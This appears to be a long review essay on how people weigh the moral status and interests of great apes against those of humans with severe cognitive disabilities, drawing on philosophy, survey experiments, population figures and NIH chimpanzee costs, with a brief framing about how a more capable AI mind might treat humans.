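# Moral concern for great apes and people with severe cognitive disabilities, and what it suggests about how advanced minds would treat humans

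## The beings compared and the terms used

Most people give some moral weight to beings who reason less well than they do, but how much they give, and on what grounds, varies a great deal. The two standard cases for studying this are the great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) and humans with severe cognitive disabilities, meaning lasting and very large limits on reasoning, language and self-care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, philosophers first compared the two groups mainly to argue about animals and abortion, with disabled people serving as test cases. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now draw on the same material because a far more capable mind might one day relate to humans roughly as humans relate to apes.

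### Why these two groups

An ape differs from a typical adult human both in species and in mental capacity. If people rank the human first, either difference could explain it. A person with a severe cognitive disability differs from the typical adult in capacity alone, which lets a researcher take the gap apart. Write T for the concern people show a typical adult, D for the concern they show a severely disabled human, and A for the concern they show an ape of similar capacity. Then:

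T − A = (T − D) + (D − A)

The first bracket holds species fixed and varies capacity. The second holds capacity fixed and varies species.

| | Typical adult capacity or more | Much lower capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | most adults (T) | people with severe cognitive disabilities (D) |
| Not human | no known animal; perhaps advanced AI | great apes (A) |

T − D and D − A always add up to T − A, but it is easy to read too much into that sum. T − D measures how much capacity adds to moral concern among humans, and D − A measures how much being human adds at low capacity. Neither measures how much high capacity would add for a being that is not human, because the table's cell for nonhumans with high capacity is empty. D − A also reflects factors other than species, such as the parents and siblings who speak up for disabled people and the rarity of apes.

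Philosophers also use this comparison to test consistency. If some humans lack self-consciousness and cannot govern their actions by reasons, then the lack of those abilities cannot by itself justify painful experiments on animals unless it would also justify them on those humans. This is the core of the species overlap argument. The usual example comes from research ethics. Most people accept primate research that could contribute significantly to human health if scientists minimize the harm. But humans who cannot consent may take part in potentially harmful research only if they are likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and their legal representatives agree, even if they understand no more of the study than a primate would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* adds an example from American drug law. The "Animal Rule" lets regulators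 approve a drug based on animal tests when human trials would be unethical or unfeasible. Tests on the animals most like humans give the best evidence, so an animal's mental likeness to humans becomes a reason to expose it to harm.

### Moral status and moral concern

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if there is at least some reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the consequences for others. A being with moral status is called a moral patient. Most adults are also moral agents, meaning they can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it, while infants are only moral patients.

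Many philosophers recognise a highest grade of moral status, called full moral status, which carries a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even for the sake of others. On the usual account, all beings above a certain threshold have full status equally, so a genius has no more of it than anyone else who meets the threshold. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, mostly have no need of such grades and count each being's interests instead. Outside philosophy, people generally grant full status to every conscious human, including those with severe cognitive impairments, but they disagree about great apes.

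In moral philosophy, "person" usually means a being with capacities such as self-awareness, reasoning and planning, whatever its species, so a chimpanzee might be a person and some humans might not. Some writers also use the word for any being with full moral status, which confuses the capacities with the status they are supposed to justify. The first sense is more useful because it leaves open whether a being must be a person to have full moral status.

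Moral concern is the weight that people in fact give to a being's interests, as shown in what they say, do, enact or pay for, whereas moral status is about what the being is owed. Suppose a woman with profound intellectual disability dies of a pneumonia that timely treatment would have cured. On the common view she had full moral status, but she did not receive the concern that goes with it. *Avoidable mortality, clinical outcomes and determinants of premature death among adults* (Yu, Sheehan and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,301 adults with severe or profound intellectual disability who died in England between 2021 and 2023. Their median age at death was 57.9 years, against 81.9 in the general adult population, and the researchers classed 39.5% of the deaths as avoidable through prevention or timely care. Neglect does not explain the whole gap in age, since many of these people also had epilepsy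 or difficulty swallowing, and the "avoidable" label is based on a standard list of causes of death rather than a finding of fault in each case. Still, England's health service does not defend the view that such patients matter less. *Cognitive Disability and Social Inequality* (Barclay, 2023) argues more generally that theories of moral status have limited bearing on the injustices disabled people face, which have more to do with an inferior social status.

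Inferring status from concern is just as unsafe. A parent has stronger reasons to save her own child than a stranger's, yet the two children have the same status. The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold, on different grounds, that death is a much smaller loss for most animals than for an ordinary adult human. Someone who agrees could save the human over the animal every time and still think they have equal status. An experimenter therefore cannot learn from a rescue choice alone what status people assign to an ape.

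Speciesism is giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species alone. Singer, who made the term famous, used it for a prejudice on a par with racism and sexism. In *The Speciesism Debate*, Hopster (2019) argues for defining the term without judging speciesism to be wrong, because people dispute whether favouring one's own species is defensible. That seems right, and it lets psychologists measure speciesism without first condemning it. Someone can reject speciesism without treating all species alike. Singer's principle is that like interests deserve equal weight, so a hungry ape's interest in eating counts as much as a hungry human's, even though they need different food.

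### The great apes

Zoologists often count humans among the great apes, but the moral debate generally uses the term only for the other seven species: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the eastern and western gorillas, and the Bornean, Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans. The International Union for Conservation of Nature classes all seven as Endangered or Critically Endangered, according to CITES, the treaty body that regulates trade in wildlife.

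The newest counts are from Indonesia, where the forestry ministry put the Sumatran orangutan at 11,694 individuals and the Tapanuli orangutan at 716, based on a 2021–2023 survey reported in Xinhua's *Survey shows Sumatran orangutan population decline amid conservation challenges* (2026). Orangutan Republik's *New Study Reveals a Troubling Decline in Sumatra’s Orangutans* (2026) says the Sumatran species has declined by 19.5% since the previous full assessment, or about 1.8% a year. In Africa, Rhein-Zeitung's *Studie* (2026) reports from an IUCN assessment that mountain gorillas, one of the eastern gorilla's two subspecies, recovered from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000, while the other, the eastern lowland (Grauer's) gorilla, lost about 60% of its population in some 20 years and now numbers fewer than 7,000. Chimpanzees and western gorillas are far more numerous, probably in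 the low hundreds of thousands each, though counts across that much forest are rough. A joint United Nations and IUCN report in 2018 found 13 of the 14 great ape subspecies in decline, all except the mountain gorilla, according to the summary in Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018*.

These numbers affect how to interpret human conduct. A government that guards the last 716 Tapanuli orangutans may be acting to preserve the species, and might do much less for 716 chimpanzees. Concern for a species is different from moral concern for each animal in it, and a government can have one without the other.

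Some findings about the minds of great apes are secure. Wild chimpanzees make tools, and neighbouring communities have different techniques that the young learn from their elders. Many chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans use a mirror to inspect marks on their own bodies that they could not otherwise see; gorillas do so less reliably. Captive apes have kept a tool for use hours later, and they take account of what a rival can see. Some have learned to communicate with many signs or symbols, though with little that linguists would call grammar. Researchers still disagree about whether apes grasp that another animal can hold a false belief. In March 2026, Mongabay's *Great apes News* carried a report that a bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend. Much of the laboratory evidence comes from a few captive animals, some with years of training, so it does not establish that most apes do the same things.

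### Severe and profound intellectual disability

Clinicians use the term "intellectual disability" and grade the condition as mild, moderate, severe or profound. *Mental Disorders and Disabilities Among Low-Income Children* (National Academies, 2015) lists the three conditions for the diagnosis in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual: deficits in intellectual functioning, deficits in adaptive functioning (the skills of daily life), and onset in childhood. Dementia in old age is excluded because it begins too late, and it raises separate problems about what the person wanted before the illness.

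People with severe intellectual disability often understand speech but have limited ability to express themselves. They can learn simple routines and some self-care but need supervision. People with profound intellectual disability communicate very little, need close help with daily care, and often have physical impairments.

Intelligence tests are of little use for people with severe or profound intellectual disability. Older classifications put severe disability between an IQ of roughly 20–25 and 35–40, and profound disability below that. The World Health Organization's current classification, ICD-11, gives the same cut-off for both, about four standard deviations below the mean (quoted in CISMeF's *Disorder of intellectual development, severe* and Find-A-Code's *6A00.3 Disorder of intellectual development, profound*). Adaptive behaviour is the main way to tell the two apart.

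Lemay, Kogan and colleagues (2022), in *An international field study of the ICD-11 behavioural indicators*, cite estimates that 0.62–3.00% of people worldwide have an intellectual disability, about 85% of them in the mild range. Yu and colleagues put the rate at 1–3% and the severe or profound share of it at about 5%, which works out to between one person in 2,000 and one in 670. *Elevated psychiatric and substance use disorders in people with intellectual disabilities*, which uses Swedish registers, reports a rate within that range, with 3,742 people diagnosed as severe or profound among 3,970,600, or about one in 1,060. The true rate may be higher, because 28% of those with an intellectual disability fell outside the three severity groups in the count. On a bell curve, only about one person in 33,000 would fall at least four standard deviations below the mean. Severe disability is most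 likely more common than that because it often has a specific genetic or organic cause and is not just the low end of ordinary variation.

Abilities vary widely within each grade. For *Reliability and Validity of the Diagnostic Instrument on Adaptive Behaviour* (2025), Drijver, Didden and Schuengel had care staff rate 73 Dutch adults on 67 everyday skills, each on a scale from 1 (virtually absent) to 5 (almost complete mastery). Adults with severe disability averaged 2.42, but their scores ranged from 1.53 to 3.81, so the most able scored well above the moderate group's average of 3.18. Scores in the profound group ranged from 1.14 to 1.96. The sample was small and left out people with the most severe sensory and motor impairments, so the real spread is probably wider. Drijver and colleagues also warn against "age equivalents", such as saying that an adult functions like a three-year-old,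 because development in this group is uneven and doesn't follow the usual order. For example, a man with a toddler's vocabulary may have decades of experience of the people around him.

### "Equal capacity" is a stipulation

The comparison requires a human and an ape who match in the relevant capacities. Clinicians have not found such a pair, and it is hard to see how they could, because a scale on which staff rate whether a man can fasten his own buttons has no counterpart for a chimpanzee. Philosophers avoid this problem by defining the category themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on cognitive disability uses "radical" cognitive disability for a condition that limits or prevents the development of self-consciousness, practical reasoning or the ability to respond to moral demands, and makes clear that the category is assumed, not diagnosed. The word comes from McMahan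 and is meant to avoid the clinical terms "severe" and "profound".

Philosophers dispute whether anyone fits the description. Eva Kittay, who objects to the comparison itself, sees no reason to assume that any human does. McMahan replies that brain development is continuous and can stop at any stage, so some people's development has very probably stopped before these capacities appeared. His argument is a good one about humans in general, but it can't show whether a particular person lacks these capacities, because her inner life may exceed what her speech, movements or brain scans reveal. Experimenters use the same device when they ask participants to suppose that a human and an ape are equally capable. The answers are then about an imagined pair, and some participants may not believe the premise.

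Many disabled people and their families find the comparison degrading. Calling it a stipulation does not answer their objection because, as disability scholars point out, readers will take the terms to refer to actual people. History supports the scholars' concern, since doctors in the United States used to let some infants with Down syndrome die.

### Three measures and two uses

Researchers measure moral concern mainly through experiments, laws and spending. In experiments, people say what they would choose, for instance which of two beings they would rescue. Preferences inferred from such answers are called stated preferences. Laws show which harms a society forbids and who can go to court over them. Spending shows what people or governments give up. Preferences inferred from what they do, such as how they spend money, are called revealed preferences. These measures can give different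 results. A country may ban experiments on apes at almost no cost while spending very little on keeping apes alive, and most of what it spends on disabled citizens may reflect how much care they need rather than how much anyone values them.

Arguments about more capable minds use this material for two purposes. The normative use concerns what such a mind ought to do. If humans owe something to apes despite the gap in ability, then a mind far more capable than humans would owe something to humans. Human behaviour proves little about this, since people may be failing in their duties. The argument depends on whether the justification for duties to apes holds for every moral agent. Moral status is supposed to give reasons of this kind, which would bind an intelligent Martian as much as a human.

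The predictive use of the comparison infers from how humans treat apes or disabled people that an advanced AI would treat humans similarly. The evidence for this inference is behaviour, and a justification for moral concern matters only if it motivates the agent. The inference also requires the causes of human concern to be present in the AI. Apes are the closer parallel because they differ from humans in both kind and capacity, as humans would from an AI. If people care for severely disabled humans largely because they are fellow humans, that care gives little reason to expect the same from a mind that is not human.

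## Surveys and experiments on whose life people would save

Participants in these studies give up nothing by stating a preference, and most are American or European. But experimenters can vary species and mental capacity separately, which is rarely possible with real cases. They can therefore estimate both T − D (the effect of capacity among humans) and D − A (the effect of species at low capacity).

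### Attitude scales and forced choices

The Speciesism Scale measures how far people agree with six general statements, such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and their score is the average, with one statement, that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, counted in reverse. Caviola and two colleagues developed the scale and compared scores with behaviour, as he describes in *The Psychology of Speciesism*. The higher people scored, the more they favoured a charity for dogs over one for pigs, and the more willing they were to give time to homeless people instead of a campaign for chimpanzees' basic rights. High scorers also tend to hold more racist and sexist views, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.41 respectively in a sample of 257 (Kahane and Caviola, 2022, *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*). These links are moderate,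 since even a correlation of 0.41 leaves more than 80% of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other.

So the scale measures something that affects choices, but it does not isolate speciesism in the strict sense. Someone who ranks humans first only because humans reason better could agree with the sample statement as readily as someone who cares only about species.

The Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston and colleagues introduced in 2016, measures how widely a person's moral concern extends. Respondents sort 30 entities, including a family member, a chimpanzee and a murderer, into four zones, from an inner circle of moral concern to outside the moral boundary. Each entity gets 3, 2, 1 or 0 points depending on its zone, for a total between 0 and 90. The total is of little use for comparing concern for apes with concern for disabled humans, because two people can have the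 same total even if they put the chimpanzee in quite different zones. Respondents also don't have to choose between entities, as they can put all 30 in the inner circle.

Forced choices remove that option. *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason to prefer them, which is that a person might love animals and dislike people yet still feel uncomfortable about saving an animal over a person. In the usual version, two individuals need urgent help but only one can have it, and participants answer on a seven-point scale from "definitely" saving one to "definitely" saving the other. In some studies the midpoint means that saving either is equally right, and in others that one should flip a coin.

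### Disabled humans and clever chimpanzees

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies of this kind with Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Its headline total of 2,217 participants is the number recruited, of whom 1,919 were analysed after exclusions.

Participants in Study 1a read about scientists who had brought together mentally impaired humans and chimpanzees to see how they solve puzzles. Some members of each species had "lower" capacity, meaning they were not self-aware, could not plan or tell right from wrong, and acted mostly on impulse. Others had "higher" capacity, with some language, some self-awareness and a basic moral sense. The instructions stressed that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had the same mental capacities, and that all of them could suffer equally. Participants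 then imagined pairs of individuals with a lethal disease and said which one in each pair should get the only dose of medicine.

To go beyond the realistic range of capacities, Study 1b described research on enhancing the brain, then asked about humans and chimpanzees with animal-level, human-level or above-human capacities. The table shows its results as averages over three dilemmas of each type.

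| Choice (first against second) | First | Either equally | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1a (250 people)** | | | |
| Lower human against lower chimpanzee | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Lower human against higher chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Higher human against lower chimpanzee | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Higher human against higher chimpanzee | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Higher human against lower human | 32.4% | 67.2% | 0.4% |
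| Higher chimpanzee against lower chimpanzee | 48.0% | 51.2% | 0.8% |
| **Study 1b (253 people)** | | | |
| Human against less capable chimpanzee | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Human against equally capable chimpanzee | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Human against more capable chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
| More capable human against less capable human | 51.4% | 47.4% | 1.2% |
| More capable chimpanzee against less capable chimpanzee | 61.7% | 37.1% | 1.2% |

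In Study 1a, species outweighed capacity. When the human and the animal had equally low capacity, the average answer was 1.92 points from the midpoint towards saving the human. When both patients were human, it was only 0.76 points towards saving the more capable one, and two thirds of participants thought saving either was equally right. When the human was more capable than the animal, the shift was 2.28 points, less than 1.92 and 0.76 combined, probably because many answers were already at the end of the scale. The 1.92 and 0.76 shifts roughly correspond to D − A and T − D respectively, except that the more capable humans were still impaired and so fall short of T.

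Study 1b included hypothetical nonhumans with high capacity, which do not exist in the real world. The preference for humans weakened considerably. Only 53.3% chose the human over a more capable chimpanzee, a share that does not differ reliably from half, though the average answer still leaned towards the human. More than a quarter chose the chimpanzee. Capacity also mattered more in choices between humans, perhaps because some of them now had extraordinary powers. These results suggest that people give capacity some weight, and that a large enough difference leads a sizeable minority to put the nonhuman first.

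All this depends on participants accepting that the human and the chimpanzee are equal in mental capacity. In Study 1a, participants rated each being's mental capacity from 0 to 100 before choosing, and the researchers excluded 41 of the 296 recruits for rating the chimpanzee at least five points below the matching human. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to see what people do when they perceive no difference. But Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that giving the chimpanzee a lower rating may itself be a way of devaluing it, so the exclusion could remove some of the attitude they were studying. They found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with everyone included.

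A matching rating is still weak evidence of belief, because it may only show that a participant remembers the instructions. Someone could repeat that the two are equal and still suspect that the human understands more than she can express. Earlier work with the Speciesism Scale relied on participants' own estimates instead. According to Caviola, participants were much more willing to help a severely mentally disabled human than a chimpanzee, even if they believed that the chimpanzee was more intelligent and more capable of suffering. Disbelief in an imposed equality can't explain that result, but other differences might. Participants may have pictured the human's grieving parents, or assumed that the human had more years left to live.

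### Whose side a rescuer should take

Some philosophers hold that a disabled human has a high moral status because members of her species typically reason well. Study 2 in *Humans first* tested whether ordinary people think this way. The 559 participants chose between humans and either monkeys or one of two versions of Atlans, an invented extraterrestrial species. In one version, a typical Atlan was as intelligent as a typical human, and a few were severely disabled. In the other, a typical Atlan was about as intelligent as a monkey, and a few were exceptionally clever. Individuals of equal ability could therefore belong to species with different typical intelligence.

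Whether Atlans were typically advanced or typically basic made little difference. Across the four human–Atlan dilemmas, 55.1% favoured the humans in the first case and 60.2% in the second. Caviola and colleagues conclude that this rules out the species-typical explanation. That is somewhat too strong, because with about 180 people in each group the true gap could be as large as roughly 15 percentage points. But if typical capacity were the main reason for putting humans first, the preference should have almost disappeared when Atlans were typically as clever as humans, and over half of participants still favoured the humans.

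When the choice was between humans and monkeys, 85.3% of participants favoured the humans, far more than when the alternative was Atlans of the same stated ability. Study 4 followed this up with 249 new participants. When asked whom to help, 63.3% put the human before an Atlan and 81.8% put the human before a monkey. When the only way to help the human was to harm the other being, 35.1% would harm the Atlan and 57% the monkey. Participants rated typical Atlans and typical monkeys as about equally intelligent and equally humanlike, but saw the monkey as much more of an animal. The researchers suggest a specific bias against animals, though they say the evidence for it is weaker than for their other findings. Perhaps people just find a clever alien easier to imagine than a clever monkey. Either way, the strength of the preference for humans depends on which nonhuman is the alternative, so a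 figure for apes may not apply to other kinds of mind.

A preference for humans can also rest on two different beliefs. Under species-relativism, every individual should favour its own species, much as parents may favour their own children. Under species-absolutism, humans are more valuable simply because they are human, so members of other species should favour them too. A human rescuer should save the human under either belief, so Caviola and colleagues used non-human rescuers to distinguish the two.

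In Study 3a, participants read about an accident that had trapped some chimpanzees and some cognitively impaired humans of comparable ability. A rescuer, either a human or a chimpanzee, could bring food to either group. Of the 394 participants, 79% of those who read about a human rescuer said he should feed the humans, and 60% of those who read about a chimpanzee rescuer said it should feed the chimpanzees. The 60% majority is hard to reconcile with pure absolutism, but pure relativism would have made the two figures equal. On a seven-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the average answer about the chimpanzee rescuer was close to neutral. The question may have been confusing, since more than a fifth of participants misidentified what it had asked. Some thought it asked them to predict what the rescuer would do or to compare which species was more moral. The pattern was the same when everyone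 who failed the checks was included.

A chimpanzee is an odd candidate for moral duties, and Study 3b avoided the difficulty by making every being as intelligent as a typical human. Its 214 participants judged a human or an Atlan rescuer:

| Rescuer and choice | Save the first | Flip a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rescuer: human or Atlan | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| Atlan rescuer: Atlan or human | 40.1% | 46.3% | 13.6% |
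| Human rescuer: human or Bredlan (a second alien species) | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Atlan rescuer: Atlan or Bredlan | 45.5% | 48.2% | 6.3% |
| Atlan rescuer: human or Bredlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |

The last row is the clearest test of absolutism, because the rescuer has no relatives on either side. Only 18.2% said that the Atlan should save the human, and 10.0% said it should save the Bredlan. Belief in an absolute superiority of humans therefore looks rare when everyone is equally intelligent, and it had no detectable link with religiosity. Relativism had more support. It implies that someone who thinks humans may put humans first because they are their own kind should also let an equally intelligent nonhuman put its own kind before humans. About 40% accepted this for the Atlan, while the largest group said it should flip a coin.

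### Children and adults

Young children have a much weaker preference than adults for saving people over animals. Wilks and colleagues asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults to choose between two sinking boats. When one boat held a person and the other a dog, 85% of adults saved the person and 8% saved the dog. Among the children, 35% saved the person, 28% saved the dog and the rest could not decide. Children rated the intelligence and feelings of people, dogs and pigs much as adults did, so ignorance of these differences does not explain their answers.

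This leaves two explanations. Children might care less about species, or they might care less about intelligence. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) separated the two with a story in which magical snow fell on people and monkeys long ago. It randomly made some of each very clever and some much less so, and their descendants inherited the change. The "really smart" ones could speak, solve hard puzzles and plan ahead, while the "less smart" ones could do none of these. A picture showed one group in green and the other in purple. The experimenters told participants that a person and a monkey of the same colour were equally smart, and that all of them could feel pain and emotions equally and survive on their own. The analysis excluded anyone who failed a comprehension question twice.

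Participants then chose between boats, and the researchers scored each answer −1 for the person, 0 for "cannot decide" and 1 for the monkey. An average of −1 would mean everyone saved the person. The researchers tested 64 American adults and 58 American children, as well as 91 Spanish adults and 94 Spanish children in parks and a primary school. The children were between six and ten years old.

| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
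|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really smart person or less smart monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Really smart person or really smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less smart person or less smart monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Less smart person or really smart monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Really smart person or "super smart" monkey | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

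In the second and third rows, which hold intelligence constant, adults in both countries clearly preferred the person, while children had a weak preference or none. This supports the idea that concern for species as such grows with age. The evidence is less clear on whether concern for intelligence also grows. American adults saved the smarter of two people and American children had no preference, but Spanish children favoured the smarter person almost as strongly as Spanish adults did. The American children were on average nearly two years younger than the Spanish children, which may have affected the results.

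The adults' answers are also a check on *Humans first*, because the snow study used a different story, recruited participants differently and added a second country. Adults again favored people over monkeys of equal capacity, but this preference was much weaker when a less smart person faced a really smart monkey. In that case, the American average of −0.16 and the spread of answers imply that about 45% chose the person and 30% the monkey. This is closer to the result for superhuman chimpanzees in Study 1b than to the 66.0% and 13.6% for modestly clever chimpanzees in Study 1a, perhaps because the monkeys in the snow story spoke fluently. Participants in *Humans first* gave more weight to intelligence when comparing chimpanzees than when comparing humans, but Caviola and colleagues found no clear difference of this kind in the snow study.

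Wilks and colleagues suggest that children learn adults' strong preference for humans during adolescence, as they become aware of how people use animals. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because they compared children with adults and didn't follow anyone over time. Among children aged five to nine, the older ones were no more inclined to favour humans than the younger ones.

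### Killing some to save others

Rescue choices show whom people put first when they can't help everyone. In other experiments, participants judge what it is acceptable to do to a being for the sake of others. On one philosophical view, rules protect humans from being sacrificed, while only the total outcome matters for animals. If most people held this view, they would not object to killing a few chimpanzees to save more chimpanzees.

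Kahane and Caviola review ten studies with 4,662 participants that tested this. In the main one, 918 people read that a virus threatened 100 individuals and that the only way to find a vaccine was to infect 10 healthy members of the same species, who would die. On a scale from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right), their average rating for killing 10 to save 100 was 2.85 for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs. They then said how many lives the killing would have to save to be right, or that no number would be enough.

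| Species | Never right to kill 10, whatever the number saved | Average number to save, among those who named one |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 65% | 201 |
| Pandas | 34% | 64 |
| Dogs | 36% | 60 |
| Squirrels | 39% | 59 |
| Chimpanzees | 30% | 53 |
| Pigs | 25% | 51 |

So most people think that killing an animal requires more than a small net gain in lives to justify it. They require roughly five chimpanzees saved for each one killed, compared with twenty humans saved for each human killed. A further study, with 124 participants, measured reluctance to harm separately from the wish to save lives. The reluctance was much weaker for animals than for humans, by more than one standard deviation, while the wish to save the larger group did not differ significantly.

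Surprisingly, people protected chimpanzees less than squirrels, even though chimpanzees are the closest to humans in mental capacity of all the animals in the table. The differences between animals were small and may not mean much. Perhaps the story about vaccine research reminded people of the laboratories that have long used chimpanzees for it. Still, these results don't show that people give apes extra protection for being like humans.

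Two smaller studies address cognitive disability directly. In one, 103 people judged the vaccine dilemma either for chimpanzees or for severely cognitively impaired humans described as less capable than chimpanzees. They found it more wrong to sacrifice the humans, with an average rating of 3.64 (lower means more wrong). The rating for humans in general was 2.85, further from the neutral midpoint, so people may protect disabled humans somewhat less than others, though the two figures come from different samples. In the other study, 203 people judged the sacrifice either of puppies or of patients in a persistent vegetative state who had permanently lost the ability to feel anything. They still rated sacrificing the patients as worse (3.10 against 3.80), so people's protection of humans does not depend entirely on what the human can feel.

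Kahane and Caviola describe an experiment in which 208 students in Oxford heard about a planned medical project. Some were told it would cause pain to 50 human infants to help thousands of other infants, and the rest were told it would cause pain to 50 young pigs to help thousands of other pigs. The students didn't know the project was fictional, and they could give part of their £3 payment to a group opposing it. On average they gave 52 pence for the infants and 21 pence for the pigs. In the infant version, 38% also wrote arguments for the campaign, compared with 19% in the pig version. The difference found in hypothetical dilemmas therefore also appears when people's own money is at stake, at least for small sums. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test with apes and disabled adults.

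### Killing compared with torture

Most of these studies concern death, and the gap between humans and apes may be smaller for suffering. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025) asked people whether it is worse to kill a being painlessly for fun or to torture it for a while and let it go. On average, 75 North Americans on Mechanical Turk thought torture was worse when the being was an unspecified animal, while 74 others thought killing was worse when it was an unspecified person.

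The contrast was less clear when 161 British psychology students judged specific victims. They rated torture as worse than killing for all eleven animals, including an orangutan, but also for seven of the eleven humans. Among the humans, this preference was clearest for a baby, a child and "a person with a severe mental disability", whom the students rated least able to think and plan. Across all victims, the more capable of thought the being seemed, the worse killing seemed relative to torture. The students answered on a single scale from "torture is much worse" to "killing is much worse", so their ratings don't show whether they gave the disabled person's life less weight or her pain more. They gave similar answers about themselves, whom they rated as highly capable, so vividly imagining the pain probably explains part of the preference. Myers and colleagues favour that kind of explanation.

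Their last experiment tested killing and torture separately. Another 163 students compared seven victims in pairs, with one group judging only killings and the other only torture. For each pair, they said which crime was worse, which criminal was more evil, which deserved more punishment, and which they would stop. A score above zero means the students condemned harm to that victim more than harm to the others.

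| Victim | Torture | Killing |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Orangutan | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Dog | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Cow | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Octopus | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Pigeon | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Ant | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The students judged harming the orangutan almost the same as harming the person, and the gap was smaller for torture than for killing. Their judgments of torture depended on how much the victim seemed able to feel. Whether the victim was human did not improve predictions of those judgments, but it greatly improved predictions for killing. People who put human lives first may therefore give an ape's pain nearly as much weight as a human's. This evidence is thin because the students were mostly women of about 19, the difference between the two harms was small, and the only human on the list was an unspecified "person".

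### How many animals equal one human

Wilks and colleagues came closest to a proper method for working out how many animals people would trade for one human, though they tested dogs and pigs rather than chimpanzees. They set one human against 1, 2, 10 and 100 of the animals and scored each choice by log₂(2x), where x is the larger number in the dilemma. Saving one human over 100 dogs therefore counted for 7.6 points, and over 10 dogs for 4.3. A participant who always favoured the human would score about 15, and one who gave both species equal weight would score 0. Adults averaged 9.89 against dogs and 12.3 against pigs, while children averaged 0.24 and 4.58.

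The adult scores don't establish an exchange rate between dogs and humans. When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 61% of adults still saved the human, so the abstract's "almost all adults" is an overstatement. Those adults might switch at 101 dogs, at a million, or never. The study did not include apes, and Wilks and colleagues warn that people might respond differently to humanlike animals such as chimpanzees.

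The Spanish adults in the snow study gave a much lower figure for monkeys. When they chose between saving one less smart person and five less smart monkeys, their average score was 0.01, where negative scores favour the person. Given the reported spread, this means that 37 saved the person, 38 saved the monkeys and 16 could not decide. Taken literally, this result makes one cognitively limited human worth about five equally limited monkeys. When the choice was between a really smart person and the same monkeys, the average moved only slightly towards the person, to −0.15. Participants had just spent several minutes on a story that described people and monkeys as equals in everything but species, and they were a convenience sample from one country. Comparing their answers with the 100 dogs therefore doesn't show that monkeys are worth twenty times as much as dogs.

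Smaller changes also shift the answers. In *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, Caviola and Capraro told some participants that emotion leads to good decisions and others that reason does. If given $100 to split between a charity for humans and one for animals, the emotion group would have given the human charity $55.20 on average, and the reason group $72.86. The same prompts shifted the choice between a human and a highly intelligent chimpanzee, though both groups strongly favoured the human. Participants said they liked humans and animals about equally but believed that humans should matter more morally, and the prompt seems to have determined which attitude they used. Participants may also have guessed from it which answer the researchers wanted.

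Answers also varied with people's experience of animals. In the boat study, children with regular exposure to dogs leaned towards the dogs (−2.26), while other children leaned towards the humans (2.40). Adults who lived around dogs favoured humans less than other adults did. The general preference for humans also appears in a large international study of dilemmas for self-driving cars, cited by Wilks and colleagues, in which sparing humans over animals was one of the two strongest preferences worldwide. But this preference does not show how many animals it would take to reverse the choice.

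In 2019 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published a small, informal survey on his blog, Slate Star Codex, asking people how many of each animal would equal one human in moral value. The typical answers roughly followed the number of neurons in the animals' cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain. A reader then asked workers on Mechanical Turk the same question and got very different answers, and Alexander partly retracted the post. The original respondents followed a blog that discusses brains and animal ethics, so they may well have had such a scale in mind already. The question also assumes that some number of animals equals a human. People who reject this can't give a true answer, and the average then depends on whether the survey leaves them out, accepts zero, or lets them enter an enormous number.

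## Public spending and legal protection for great apes

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the United States government's medical research agency, bred chimpanzees for experiments and has paid for their care since it stopped needing them. Its accounts are among the few that show what a state spends to keep an individual ape alive.

### The surplus chimpanzees

Scientists infected chimpanzees with hepatitis viruses, HIV and malaria because chimpanzees are genetically so close to humans, according to *NIH Chimpanzee Management Program* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. *Projected Extinction Year and Lifetime Maintenance Costs* (Ely, 2025) traces the surplus of laboratory chimpanzees to 1986, when NIH set out to breed a self-sustaining population, mainly for AIDS research. Chimpanzees were then the only laboratory primates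 that HIV-1 could infect. But infected chimpanzees did not develop AIDS, and over the next decade researchers switched to macaques, monkeys that fall ill when given a hybrid of HIV and its monkey counterpart. At the peak, American laboratories held about 1,800 chimpanzees.

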